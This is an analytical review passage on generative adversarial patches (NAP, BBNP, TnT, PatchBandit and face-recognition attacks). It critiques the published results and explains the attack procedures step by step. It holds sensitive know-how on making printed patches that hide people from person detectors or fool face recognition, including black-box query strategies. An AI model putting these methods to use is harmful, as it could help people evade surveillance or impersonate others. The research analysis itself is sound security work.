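Researchers could test the search by planting a weakness in a detector. They would generate an image of a dog from a secret latent code, then retrain the detector until it misses anyone wearing that image or a close variant. This would guarantee that the generator can produce an excellent patch. If NAP, starting from many other codes, seldom found that patch or one equally strong, the search would be at fault. Success would be harder to interpret, because a planted weakness might be easier to find than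 a natural one.

GAN patches could lose attack strength because they look natural or because the generator can produce only a limited range of images. Separating these causes requires pictures from outside the generator. One could paste a million real photographs onto people, one at a time, and compare the strongest with the strongest of a million random BigGAN outputs. Neither set would be optimized, so the search method wouldn't affect the comparison. If the best photographs were clearly stronger, that would suggest that the generator's limited range weakens the patches.

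If Hu and colleagues are right that detectors resist natural patches because they were trained on so much natural variation, then adding many photographs of people in picture T-shirts to the training data should strengthen that resistance. New NAP patches made against the retrained detector should lose more of their effect than new pixel-optimized patches do. If both lost the same amount, exposure to natural variation would not explain the gap in attack strength.

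## Searching the latent space without the detector's gradients

NAP needs the detector's weights to backpropagate through it. An attacker who can only submit images and read the boxes and scores can still search the latent space by trying small changes to the latent code and measuring which ones lower the scores. BBNP (black-box naturalistic patch), the attack in *Patch of Invisibility*, works this way. It keeps NAP's BigGAN, smoothness term and clipping, but replaces the exact gradient with an estimate.

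### Estimating a gradient from scores

One iteration of BBNP has five steps:

1. Take the current latent code $z$ and draw $n$ noise vectors $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ of the same length, with every entry from a standard normal distribution. The main comparison used $n=110$.
2. Generate a patch from each perturbed code, $P_i=G(z+\sigma\epsilon_i)$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation.
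3. Paste each patch on people in photographs, with random changes to its rotation, brightness and size. Run the detector and compute a loss $F_i$ for each patch.
4. Average the noise vectors, weighting each by its loss, to estimate the gradient.
5. Move $z$ against the estimate, then clip every entry to the range from −10 to 10.

Steps 4 and 5 are, in symbols,

$$\tilde\nabla_z L=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i,\qquad z_t=\pi\big(z_{t-1}-\alpha\tilde\nabla_z L\big),$$

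where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\pi$ is the same clipping function as in NAP, with $\tau=10$ instead of 50. As in NAP, Adam carries out the update.

To see why the weighted average works, let $g$ be the true gradient. For small $\sigma$, the loss at a perturbed code is approximately $F(z)+\sigma\,\epsilon\cdot g$. Multiplying by $\epsilon/\sigma$ and averaging over many draws gives

$$\frac{F(z)}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon]+\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\epsilon^{\mathsf T}]\,g=g,$$

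because the noise averages to zero and its entries are independent with variance 1.

With few draws, though, the noise doesn't average to zero. Suppose the code is a single number, $\sigma=0.1$, and the loss is 0.60 at the current code, 0.62 for $\epsilon=1$ and 0.58 for $\epsilon=-1$. One draw of each gives $(0.62-0.58)/0.2=0.2$, the correct slope. Two draws of +1 give 6.2, and two draws of −1 give −5.8, which has the wrong sign. Subtracting 0.60 from each loss first would give 0.2 in all three cases. The published formula doesn't include this subtraction, although the software may well do so. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar estimator and standardizes the scores.

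The paper's pseudocode also mistakenly sets the new latent code to $\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_i F_i\epsilon_i$, omitting the previous latent code, the minus sign and the clipping. A program that followed it literally would discard its progress at every iteration. The update equation elsewhere in the paper includes all three, so the researchers presumably ran that version.

### The loss and its class term

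BBNP adds a third term to NAP's loss:

$$L_{total}=L_{det}+\lambda_{tv}L_{tv}+\lambda_{cls}L_{cls},\qquad \lambda_{tv}=0.1.$$

The detection loss again multiplies objectness by the person score, but sums this product over all the person boxes in a photograph, whereas NAP takes only the highest. The formula in an early version of the paper then averages over the population of candidate patches, which, taken literally, would give every candidate the same loss. The intended average must be over the photographs, separately for each candidate.

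The class term $L_{cls}$ comes from ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and is low when ResNet-50 assigns the patch to the intended class. The researchers added it because their patches came out "very abstract" and apparently far from the images the generator had learned to make. They also write that a class-conditional BigGAN guarantees the class of the patch, but such a guarantee would make the extra term unnecessary. Their need for the term is consistent with the earlier argument that the class label affects the picture less as the entries of the code grow.

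An attacker needs to estimate the gradient of only the detection term. The generator and ResNet-50 run on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker can compute exact gradients for the smoothness and class terms. BBNP estimates all three together, which adds avoidable noise.

The early version also compares the product of the two scores with objectness alone. The researchers found the product better on Tiny-YOLOv3 and about equal on Tiny-YOLOv4, contrary to the result of Thys and colleagues. But they appear to have judged this from the loss curves. A product of two probabilities cannot exceed either one, so its curve would tend to be lower even if the patches were equally good.

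### Why a short code helps

A simple way to estimate a gradient is to nudge each number up and down in turn, which takes two queries per number. That is 240 queries for BigGAN's 120-number code, but 98,304 for the 49,152 values in a 128 × 128 pixel patch, so a single gradient would use most of BBNP's budget of 110,000 queries. The paper is inconsistent about these sizes, giving the code 120 or 128 numbers and the patch a width of 128 or 256 pixels, but estimating a gradient for the code takes far fewer queries with any of them.

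BBNP gets by with fewer than two queries per number because it accepts a rough estimate. If the loss is linear and the constant part has been subtracted, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d+1)/n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of values being searched. With 110 candidates, this is 0.69 for 120 latent numbers and 0.05 for 49,152 pixel values. A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect direction.

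This makes the short code look better than it is, since a latent step can use only the part of the pixel gradient that lies in directions the generator can change the patch. If the detector's gradient pointed in a random direction, that part would have about 4.9% of the gradient's length. With estimation error included, a latent step would then be 3.4% as efficient as an exact pixel step that changed the patch by the same amount, while an estimated pixel step would be 4.7% as efficient.

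Having few dimensions is not enough; the generator's directions must also affect the detector more than random directions do. They probably do, because resizing the patch removes much of the fine pixel detail.

### Population size and class weight

An early version of the paper gives scores for 16 runs, covering four population sizes, two class weights and two detectors. The table shows the mAP in percent.

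| Population | Tiny-YOLOv3, $\lambda_{cls}=0.1$ | Tiny-YOLOv3, $\lambda_{cls}=0.2$ | Tiny-YOLOv4, $\lambda_{cls}=0.1$ | Tiny-YOLOv4, $\lambda_{cls}=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.1 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| 70 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 16.3 | 33.3 |
| 90 | 24.6 | 33.4 | 16.9 | 32.7 |
| 110 | 23.2 | 30.0 | 20.7 | 18.8 |

Doubling the class weight raised the average score from 23.8% to 29.7%, so pushing the patch harder to resemble a recognizable subject apparently weakened the attack. However, the lower weight gave the stronger attack in only five of the eight pairs, and each score comes from a single experiment.

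Averaged over the other settings, the detection scores improve steadily with population, from 29.6% at 50 to 23.2% at 110. This is as expected if larger populations give better gradient estimates, though they also use more queries per iteration. The researchers concluded that a population of 70 gave the lowest loss and suggested that a rougher gradient estimate helps the search explore, but the detection scores don't support this.

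The paper's headline result for Tiny-YOLOv3, 23.2%, is the best of these eight runs on that detector. Their average is 28.4%.

### Separating the prior from the search

The latest version of the paper compares attacks on five detectors, each with a budget of 110,000 queries for the attacks that see only scores. The detectors are Tiny-YOLOv3, Tiny-YOLOv4, YOLOv5s, SSD-L (a small single-pass detector) and L-DETR (a lightweight detector built on a transformer). The results on Tiny-YOLOv3 were:

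| Attack | What it searches | How it searches | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | Latent code | Exact gradient (white-box) | 16.9% |
| BBNP | Latent code | Estimated gradient | 23.2% |
| Sparse-RS | Pixels | Random changes | 41.6% |
| Random latent search | Latent code | Random codes | 68.2% |
| NES | Pixels | Estimated gradient | About 80% |

Two of these attacks serve as controls for BBNP. Random latent search uses the same image prior but doesn't follow a gradient, and it scores 45 points worse. NES (natural evolution strategies) estimates a gradient much as BBNP does but changes pixels directly, and it scores about 57 points worse.

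Neither the latent space nor NES helped much by itself. Hu and colleagues measured 67.52% on this detector with a plain grey patch and 78.91% with random noise. Their photographs and patch sizes differ from those used for BBNP, but the figures suggest that the best picture from random latent search was no better than a grey square, and that NES on pixels barely improved on noise. Strong patches must be very rare among BigGAN's ordinary outputs, so starting NAP's search from the best of many random codes, an option raised earlier, would probably not help much.

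Sparse-RS reached 41.6% without a generator, so searching pixels with scores alone can work. NES may have failed more because it adds independent noise to every pixel than because it lacks an image prior. Sparse-RS, which also makes random changes, beat random latent search by almost 27 points. However, the two attacks differ in more than the space they search, because Sparse-RS builds on changes that have already helped, while random latent search apparently tries unrelated codes. A fairer control would change the latent code a little at a time and keep every change that lowers the loss.

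The ranking of the attacks also depends on the detector. On YOLOv5s and SSD-L, random latent search was second to BBNP among attacks that use only the detector's scores.

The comparison also depends on how well the researchers tuned the rival attacks. In an earlier version of the paper, a pixel attack based on the same Sparse-RS method scored 79.64% on Tiny-YOLOv3, 38 points worse than in the latest version. The strongest rival was then the Square Attack, which changes whole regions of the patch at once, at 55.60%, so the researchers could describe BBNP as more than twice as good as the next-best black-box attack. With Sparse-RS at 41.6%, the ratio is 1.8. Even the worst of BBNP's eight scores on this detector, 33.4%, beat these rivals.

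Doing without the detector's gradients made BBNP 6.3 points worse than NAP, or 11.5 points worse by BBNP's average score. The true gap may be larger. NAP scored 16.9% in this comparison, which is probably not its best, since Hu and colleagues reached 10.02% on the same detector with their own NAP patch.

### L-DETR and transfer

BBNP was much more effective than NAP against L-DETR, reducing its AP to 57.3% compared with 86.6% for NAP. An estimated gradient is unlikely to work better than the exact one. NAP's search seems to have failed altogether on this detector, since random latent search gave practically the same AP, 87.0%. The result is therefore good evidence that BBNP works on a transformer, but not that it is a better search method than NAP.

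One possible explanation is that NAP got stuck where BBNP didn't. By averaging over perturbed codes, BBNP follows the slope of a smoothed loss. In the earlier example of a generator with one latent number and a pixel value of $z^3-3z$, gradient descent from $z=0$ stopped at $z=1$. Averaged over noise of size $\sigma$, the pixel value becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z+\sigma\epsilon)^3-3(z+\sigma\epsilon)\big]=z^3-3(1-\sigma^2)z.$$

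For $\sigma>1$, the dip at $z=1$ disappears and the search continues to the much better solution at $z=-3$. For $\sigma=0.5$, the dip only moves to $z\approx0.87$, so small perturbations would not help much. A simpler explanation is that NAP's loss and settings, which Hu and colleagues chose for YOLO detectors, suit L-DETR badly. Running NAP on L-DETR from several starting codes, with and without noise in the code, would help distinguish these explanations.

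The researchers' results table shows that BBNP beats only one of the two white-box attacks they tested on YOLOv5s, and only one on SSD-L, although they also write that it beats the white-box approaches on both detectors.

In the transfer tests, the patches that Sparse-RS and the Square Attack generated on YOLOv5s worked better against Tiny-YOLOv3 than those they generated on Tiny-YOLOv3 directly. Direct access to a detector should be an advantage, so this suggests that the attacks on Tiny-YOLOv3 produced much weaker patches than they could have. NAP showed the same pattern between YOLOv3tiny and YOLOv3, even though it used exact gradients.

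### What the attacker needs

The budget of 110,000 queries is 110 candidate patches times 1,000 iterations, so each "query" is a candidate patch, not an image. Each candidate's loss is computed from a set of photographs, but the paper doesn't report how many. With eight photographs per candidate, the attack would submit 880,000 images to the detector, and with 100, 11 million. A full NAP run puts about 614,000 images through the detector and also computes gradients for each.

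BBNP needs confidence scores as well as boxes. If a system reports only that it has found a person, a small change to the patch usually doesn't change the output, and the estimated gradient is zero or pure noise. A system that hides boxes below a threshold causes a milder problem, because the attacker can't tell a box just under the threshold from one far below it. An attacker facing a closed camera system at a guarded entrance gets neither scores nor hundreds of thousands of attempts. The attack is more realistic against a detector that the attacker can buy or reach through an online service.

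An attacker in that position could also skip the queries and rely on transfer. BBNP's average of 28.4% on Tiny-YOLOv3 is hardly better than the 32.12% that Hu and colleagues got on the same detector with a NAP patch trained only on YOLOv2, though the comparison is rough because the tests differed. Querying the victim detector is more useful when its architecture is unlike any the attacker can train on.

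### PatchBandit's comparison

MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe their attack, PatchBandit, as far more efficient than BBNP. Like BBNP, PatchBandit uses only the detector's scores, but it searches pixels rather than a latent space. At each iteration, it picks a promising place in the photograph, tests random changes to the patch there and updates the pixels with an NES-style estimate. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

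MohajerAnsari and colleagues write that PatchBandit succeeds on 77.5% of images "in the same setting" with a median of 49 calls, more than three orders of magnitude below BBNP's 110,000 queries. Another of their tables lists 1,079 queries for the same version of the attack, with the same success rate and patch area. The two numbers are consistent if 49 is the number of iterations, each with 22 runs of the detector, plus one run at the start ($49\times22+1=1{,}079$). The same formula reproduces other pairs of figures in their tables, such as 8 and 177 for Faster R-CNN. If so, PatchBandit uses about 100 times fewer queries than BBNP.

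Even this factor isn't a like-for-like comparison, because PatchBandit makes a new patch for each photograph, whereas BBNP makes one patch for use on many people. PatchBandit would match BBNP's 110,000 queries after about 100 photographs, or more if the count were in images, since a BBNP query can involve several. PatchBandit can also put its patch anywhere in the image, and it has no generator to keep the patch looking natural.

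The tests also differ in their targets, measures and detectors. PatchBandit tries to suppress whichever class the detector reported most confidently, which may be a boat or a bicycle rather than a person. It succeeds if that class loses at least 0.25 in confidence and ends at 0.10 or below, so a boat that the detector now reports as a cat counts as a success. PatchBandit's 77.5% is for YOLOv5, while BBNP's 23.2% is an average precision on Tiny-YOLOv3. The comparison does show that fooling a detector on one known photograph can take few queries. Finding out whether BBNP wastes queries on its own task would require a test with one reusable patch, the same photographs and a count of every image submitted.

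### Changes between versions

The first version of *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) tested two detectors and reports in its abstract that the attack works "both digitally and physically". Photographs show the detector missing people with a printed patch, in bright and in low light. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the group's own work, repeats that printed patches concealed people. A later version of *Patch of Invisibility* describes BBNP as the "first and only direct physical black-box attack" of its kind.

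The latest version of *Patch of Invisibility* adds detectors and comparisons with white-box methods but leaves real-world tests to future work, though its title still contains the word "Physical". MohajerAnsari and colleagues list BBNP as having no physical test yet. This matches the latest version but omits the photographs in an earlier one, which show successful examples but don't give a measured detection rate.

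The reported latent limit for all experiments also changed, from 20 in the first version to 10 in the latest, but the best score on Tiny-YOLOv3 is 23.2% in both. Either the search never reached the lower limit, or one of the two reported limits is wrong.

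## Latent search against classifiers and face recognition

Latent search looks far more successful against image classifiers than against person detectors. Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021) used it in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* to make flower patches that work from the corner of a photograph. When one of these patches is in the picture, a classifier assigns the attacker's chosen class to about 95% of photographs.

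### How TnT finds a flower

Doan and colleagues wanted to show that the attack needs few resources, so they trained a small GAN themselves with off-the-shelf software. A web crawler collected the training set, 945 flower pictures from Google Images. The generator's latent code has 128 numbers, and the attack runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of photographs and draw a latent code $z$ from a standard normal distribution.
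2. Generate a flower, cut it out of its background and paste it in the lower right corner of each photograph.
3. Run the classifier and compute the loss.
4. Change each entry of $z$ by 0.01, in whichever direction lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 20 times.
6. If the flower fools enough of the batch, test it on validation photographs and accept it if its success rate there is high enough. Otherwise, draw a new code and start again.

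The update in step 4 is $z\leftarrow z-0.01\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z L)$, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The published pseudocode places this update after the 20 repetitions instead of inside them, just before the program draws a new code. A program that followed it literally would discard every update and search at random. Doan and colleagues describe the search as iterative, so they presumably ran the version above.

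Twenty steps of 0.01 can move each entry of the latent code by at most 0.2, and the whole code by at most $0.2\sqrt{128}\approx2.3$. An ordinary code has a length of about 11.3, so the final flower is always close to a random output of the generator. TnT therefore needs no limit on the latent code to keep it in the range used in training. But such a short search can't improve a poor starting code much, so much of the attack's success probably comes from drawing new codes.

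For a targeted attack, the loss has two parts:

$$L=\ell(x',y_{target})-\lambda\,\ell(x',y_{source}).$$

Here $x'$ is the photograph with the flower, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to a label. The first part falls as the target label becomes more probable, and the second falls as the correct label becomes less probable. Doan and colleagues added the second part because it helps the search converge faster.

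The weight $\lambda$, whose value they don't give, also determines how the search treats every other class. If $a_k$ is the classifier's raw score for class $k$, before it converts the scores to probabilities, the loss equals

$$L=\lambda a_{source}-a_{target}+(1-\lambda)\log\sum_k e^{a_k}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the last term disappears, and the loss is the difference between two scores. A flower could then lower the loss while the classifier outputs "daisy", which is neither the correct label nor the target. The acceptance test counts only photographs that receive the target label, so it excludes these failures.

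### Results on ImageNet and other tasks

Doan and colleagues searched for each patch using 100 ImageNet photographs, then tested it on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The patches cover 10% to 20% of each image.

| Target class | Classifier | Success on 100 images | Success on 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custard apple | VGG-16 | 96% | 94.14% |
| Artichoke | Inception-V3 | 94% | 94.51% |
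| Pineapple | WideResNet50 | 96% | 94.21% |
| Conch | WideResNet50 | 97% | 95.13% |

The larger test matters because the attacker keeps only patches that do well on the small sample, so the small-sample figures slightly overstate how well those patches work.

They also pasted the conch patch in nine different places. Its success rate on the 50,000 images ranged from 91.76% at the left edge to 96.52% in the upper right corner. Only three of the other eight positions beat the lower right corner on the full set, although they write that moving the patch away from that corner increases its success, possibly because it then covers the main object. At the centre, where the patch should hide the most, the success rate was 94.56%. This is good evidence for another of their conclusions, that the patch doesn't work by covering things up.

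The attack also worked on smaller tasks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, a flower made the classifier label 90.12% of images "car". On German traffic signs, where any wrong label counted as a success, the success rate was 95.75%. On photographs of public figures, five different flowers, each tested in the lower right corner, made a face classifier label between 85.95% and 97.28% of images "Barack Obama".

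To measure the effect of occlusion, Doan and colleagues pasted 256 plain colours and 256 real flower pictures in the same corner, covering about 20% of the image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier misclassified 21.1% without a patch, 24.85% with a colour and 30.49% with a flower. Occlusion increased errors more on traffic signs, where plain colours raised the error rate from 3.23% to 20.73%. These figures count any wrong label, so an ordinary flower would produce a specific target label far less often.

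The paper reports very small standard deviations for these controls and concludes that no particular flower is much more effective than the rest. The figures can't be right as described. On 100 photographs, each flower's error rate is a whole number of percent, and whole numbers that average 24.62 have a standard deviation of at least 0.485, but the paper gives 0.305. This is probably the standard error of the mean, which for 256 flowers is 16 times smaller than the standard deviation. The standard deviation would then be about 4.9 points. Even a flower three standard deviations above the average would cause errors on only about 39% of photographs, so the conclusion that ordinary flowers are weak attacks still holds.

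Resemblance to the target is harder to rule out. Doan and colleagues say they chose target classes at random, but three of the four in the table are plants, while only about 30 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are fruit, vegetables or flowers. The search may succeed more easily when a flower can be made to look like the target. An artichoke is a flower bud, so classifying a large artichoke-like flower as "artichoke" is a less surprising mistake than classifying it as "conch". Showing the classifier each patch on its own would be a useful check.

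To test the patches physically, Doan and colleagues printed them at 300 dots per inch without correcting the colours, and filmed them with an iPhone 6S. The videos cover ImageNet objects and faces, indoors and outdoors, under different lighting and from different angles. More than 90% of frames received the target label. They don't report the number of frames or the result with an ordinary printed flower as a control. The missing control matters less than it would for a person detector, because a classifier rarely mistakes a stranger for Barack Obama by chance, while a detector can easily miss someone.

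### Defences and transfer between classifiers

Doan and colleagues also attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to withstand patches. The flower patches covered 11 × 11 pixels of a 32 × 32 image. The comparison includes LaVAN, an earlier attack that optimizes pixels to make small, noisy patches.

| Patch | Accuracy with the DOA defence | Accuracy with the AT-FullLO defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.44% |
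| Patches from the defence's own tests | 80.43% | 72.2% |
| LaVAN | 84.64% | 78.44% |
| TnT | 13.78% | 11.02% |

The target class was "car", and a tenth of CIFAR-10 images show cars, so a perfect attack would still leave an accuracy of about 10%. TnT came close. Doan and colleagues suggest that the defences had prepared the classifiers for noise-like patches, while flower patches exploit natural features. They expect training on flower patches to help against flowers but not against some other natural subject.

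Transfer to other networks was much less reliable. The table below shows two of the six patches tried on them, each tested on 100 images. Any wrong label counted as a success. The first column of figures is each network's ordinary error rate on ImageNet.

| Network under attack | Errors without a patch | Patch made on SqueezeNet | Patch made on WideResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet50 | 21.5% | 36% | 97% |
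| Inception-V3 | 22.6% | 42% | 77% |
| ResNet18 | 30.2% | 51% | 67% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.9% | 99% | 77% |
| VGG-16 | 28.4% | 47% | 78% |
| MnasNet | 26.5% | 48% | 63% |

The SqueezeNet patch adds an average of 19 points to the ordinary error rate of networks it was not made for, and the WideResNet50 patch adds 42. On WideResNet50, the SqueezeNet patch is only slightly stronger than a random real flower. Doan and colleagues conclude that patches made for more accurate networks transfer better. The other four networks roughly fit this pattern, but each had only one patch, so some of the differences could come from the starting code. Doan and colleagues did not test whether the patches also make other networks predict the chosen label, which is harder.

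### Dropping the natural look

In a second version of the attack, Doan and colleagues gave up natural-looking patches. The program draws a new latent code at every iteration, and the optimizer changes the generator's weights instead of the code. The loss is the same as before and doesn't reward flowers, so the generator gradually loses its image prior, stops producing flowers, and learns to turn any code into a strong patch.

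They compared these patches with LaVAN on Inception-V3, using 14 target classes and patches that cover 2% of the image. The new patches succeeded on 98.1% of images, compared with 74.1% for LaVAN's. When success required a confidence of at least 0.9, the rates were 72.9% and 28.3%. This second difference is the gain of "up to 44%" in the paper's introduction. Pavlitskaya and colleagues credit TnT's realistic patches with a success rate up to three times LaVAN's, but that advantage comes from the version whose patches no longer look like flowers.

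TnT's flowers become highly effective only when they cover more than about 10% of the image. Without the natural look, a patch reaches nearly 100% success on VGG-16 when it covers about 5%, and on Inception-V3 even 2% is enough. The natural look therefore requires at least twice the area, and possibly five times. This increase in area is no smaller than for person detectors. Raising NAP's patch scale from 0.2 to 0.3, which was enough to overtake the Thys patch on YOLOv4tiny, increases the area by a factor of 1.5 or 2.25, depending on the definition of scale.

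Doan and colleagues found TnT about as effective as the pixel-optimized patch of Brown and colleagues at the same size, so TnT shows no loss of effectiveness against that baseline. But Doan and colleagues' own unrestricted patches easily beat the Brown patch, so the Brown patch is not a good estimate of the best possible patch.

### Why the cost seems smaller than for person detectors

Still, a success rate of 94% looks much better than NAP's results on most detectors. The explanations below are inferences, because no one has run matched attacks on both tasks.

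Patch area probably explains part of the difference. A patch that covers 20% of a 224 × 224 pixel image has about 10,000 pixels, minus any the attacker removes as background. NAP's patch covers 20% of a person's bounding box. If the box takes up 5% of a 416 × 416 image, the patch has only about 1,700 pixels.

TnT can also discard failures. It draws new codes until a patch passes the validation test, so the published success rates describe selected patches, not typical runs. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) mainly study faces, but they also used BigGAN to attack ImageNet classifiers, apparently with one 100-step search per photograph. With patches that covered 20% of the image, pixel optimization produced the target label for 100% of photographs and latent search for 52.4%. At 7%, the figures were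 89.9% and 11.0%. Each patch had to work on only one photograph, which should be easier than TnT's task. Making patches look natural can thus greatly lower success rates on classifiers too, and restarts may be why TnT's results don't show this. Doan and colleagues don't report how many codes they drew.

The attacks also have different aims. A targeted attack on a classifier succeeds once the target label scores higher than the rest, and the patch itself can supply the evidence for that label. To hide a person from a detector, the patch has to push the score of every box around that person below the threshold, even though the head and legs remain visible. An experiment could test this explanation by using latent search to make a detector report an extra object, such as a toaster, with the same patch area and number of restarts as in a hiding attack.

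### Searching BigGAN's internal layers

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, gave the search more freedom by changing the values inside BigGAN's layers, along with slight changes to its inputs. A layer passes on thousands of values, so the patch can change in many more directions than the 120 that the latent code allows. Some of the resulting combinations can't come from any latent code, however, which makes the generator a weaker image prior. Casper and colleagues made up for this with extra terms in the loss:

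$$L=L_{target}+\lambda_1L_{tv}+\lambda_2L_{fake}+\lambda_3H-\lambda_4L_{self}.$$

$L_{target}$ is the cross-entropy for the target label when the patch is in a photograph, and $L_{tv}$ is the total variation. The other terms are computed on the patch alone. $L_{fake}$ is low when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as a real picture. $H$, the entropy of a classifier's output, is low when the patch clearly resembles some class. $L_{self}$ is the cross-entropy for the target label, and subtracting it discourages the patch from looking like the target, which addresses the problem of the artichoke-like flower.

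One experiment compared seven versions of the method against ResNet50, using 250 patches for each version, with each patch covering one sixteenth of the image. Optimizing pixels directly, without the generator or the extra terms, gave the weakest attack. The generator seems to have made the patches stronger in this experiment.

The comparison may be unfair to pixel optimization, though. Casper and colleagues kept only patches that the classifier didn't label as the target when shown alone. Pixel-optimized patches often resemble their target, as the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues did, so this rule may have removed some of the strongest ones. Resemblance alone had little effect at this patch size, since pasting in real pictures of the target class gave the target label an average confidence of only 0.0024.

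For a physical test, they made 100 patches, printed the ten with the highest confidence and photographed each next to nine objects. The target label received an average confidence of 0.312, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally, but the result varied greatly between photographs (standard deviation 0.318). They also optimized patches on an ensemble of other networks and tested them on ResNet50. Many failed, but a "sizable fraction" gave the target label an average confidence above 0.1. Two networks in the ensemble were versions of ResNet50, which may have helped.

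Casper and colleagues wanted to learn which features mislead a classifier, and they used their patches to find ordinary photographs that work as attacks. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". They tried up to ten pictures for this attack and showed the six best results out of 50 bee photographs, so the example doesn't indicate a typical success rate. But it shows that an unoptimized natural picture can be a strong attack in the right scene, even if a randomly chosen one is weak.

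Classifiers can also be defended against natural-looking patches. Casper and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish similar classes, such as lions and tigers, and put their patches in half of the training images. Accuracy against patch attacks rose by an average of 60 percentage points. This fits Doan and colleagues' suggestion that a defence works against the kind of patch it was trained on.

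### A face generator that improves transfer

Xiao and colleagues argue that a generator can help a patch transfer to unknown models. A face recognition model $f$ turns a photograph into a list of numbers and compares two photographs by the distance between their lists:

$$D_f(x_s,x_t)=\lVert f(x_s)-f(x_t)\rVert^2.$$

A dodging attack raises this distance so that the model fails to recognize the attacker, while an impersonation attack lowers the distance to a photograph of someone else. Xiao and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't query $f$ and has to optimize the patch on a substitute model.

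The researchers first tried pixel optimization on a region shaped like a pair of glasses. The resulting patches nearly always fooled the substitute model, but how well they transferred to other models depended heavily on the starting picture. Transfer also got worse when the researchers allowed large pixel changes, and a limit of about 40 on a scale from 0 to 255 worked best. They concluded that the patches were overfitting, meaning the patches exploited quirks of the substitute that other models don't share.

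They then searched the latent space of a StyleGAN2 trained on faces and cut a glasses-shaped patch out of the generated face. The table shows success rates for patches made on ArcFace and tested on two other models and two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. The faces come from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs.

| Aim | Method | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
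| Dodging | Pixel optimization | 29.75% | 70.50% | 16.25% | 73.50% |
| Dodging | Latent search | 61.00% | 93.75% | 79.75% | 99.00% |
| Impersonation | Pasting in the target's own eye region | 37.00% | 30.00% | 24.25% | 9.00% |
| Impersonation | Pixel optimization, starting from the target's face | 49.75% | 34.25% | 25.25% | 7.50% |
| Impersonation | Latent search | 58.25% | 46.25% | 34.25% | 17.00% |

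Latent search does better in every column, and both methods fool ArcFace itself almost every time. The very large gains for dodging call for some caution because the main text gives a limit of 40 for all pixel attacks, while the appendix gives 255 for dodging, which is practically no limit. If the appendix is right, the dodging baseline used a setting that transferred poorly in the impersonation tests. The impersonation gains are smaller but were measured against a better baseline. However, with FaceNet as the substitute, pixel optimization from the target's face usually transferred better than latent search.

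The row for pasting in the target's eyes helps explain why the prior works. Different models have learned to compare eyes and eyebrows, so a patch with the right facial features affects them all. Some of the success therefore comes from really looking like the target, as with a good mask. Latent search does better than pasting because it can also choose features that suit the attacker's face.

Results with other generators confirm that looking natural is not enough for a patch to transfer between models. With a StyleGAN2 trained on cars, latent search still fooled ArcFace in 98.5% of impersonation attempts, but only 9.5% transferred to CosFace and 10.75% to FaceNet, far worse than with pixel optimization. A generator with random weights succeeded in only 26.25% of attempts even on ArcFace.

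Xiao and colleagues also compared StyleGAN2's latent spaces. On ArcFace, the attack succeeded in 41.75% of attempts when they searched $z$, 95.75% when they searched the intermediate vector $w$, and 100% when they searched a separate $w$ for each layer of the generator. Hu and colleagues searched only $z$, which might help explain why their anime faces were so much weaker than BigGAN's dogs. However, 100 steps of about 0.01 can't move an entry of $z$ far, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure whether the more successful searches produced less natural faces.

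In a physical test, one volunteer wore printed glasses to impersonate three people. The latent patches produced higher similarity to the target than pixel patches in five of six comparisons on two unseen models, and nearly equal similarity in the sixth.

Later work has kept this approach and added 3D faces. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) introduces Face3DAdv, which optimizes patches under simulated changes of a 3D face. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) uses Face3DAdv and Xiao and colleagues' attack to test a defence. It searches EG3D, a GAN that can render a face from different viewpoints, with 150 steps of the Adam optimizer. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) repeats the explanation that a face generator narrows the gap between the substitute and target models' responses.

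### When a generator helps transfer

The result was the opposite for person detectors, where NAP's dog patches had about half the Thys patch's effect on unfamiliar detectors. The experiment with cars suggests an explanation for both findings, which is that a generator may help only if it draws features that every model needs for its task. Faces meet this condition for face recognition, but dogs do not meet it for person detection.

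Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports this explanation. They made targeted patches on a CIFAR-10 classifier and tried them on four others. The patches measured 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the image. These are the average success rates on the four unseen classifiers:

| Patch | Average success |
|---|---|
| Pixel optimization | 30.5% |
| Latent search without a chosen subject | 25.6% |
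| Generated picture of the target class, not optimized | 32.1% |
| Latent search within the target class | 80.1% |

Latent search without a chosen subject did no better than pixel optimization, and worse than pasting in a picture of the target class. The large gain came from searching among pictures of the target. The two latent searches also used different latent spaces, so the subject may not account for the whole difference between them. On ImageNet, latent search within the target class again transferred better than pixel optimization, but it succeeded on unseen classifiers only 6.6% to 25.1% of the time, with a patch that covered 29% of the image.

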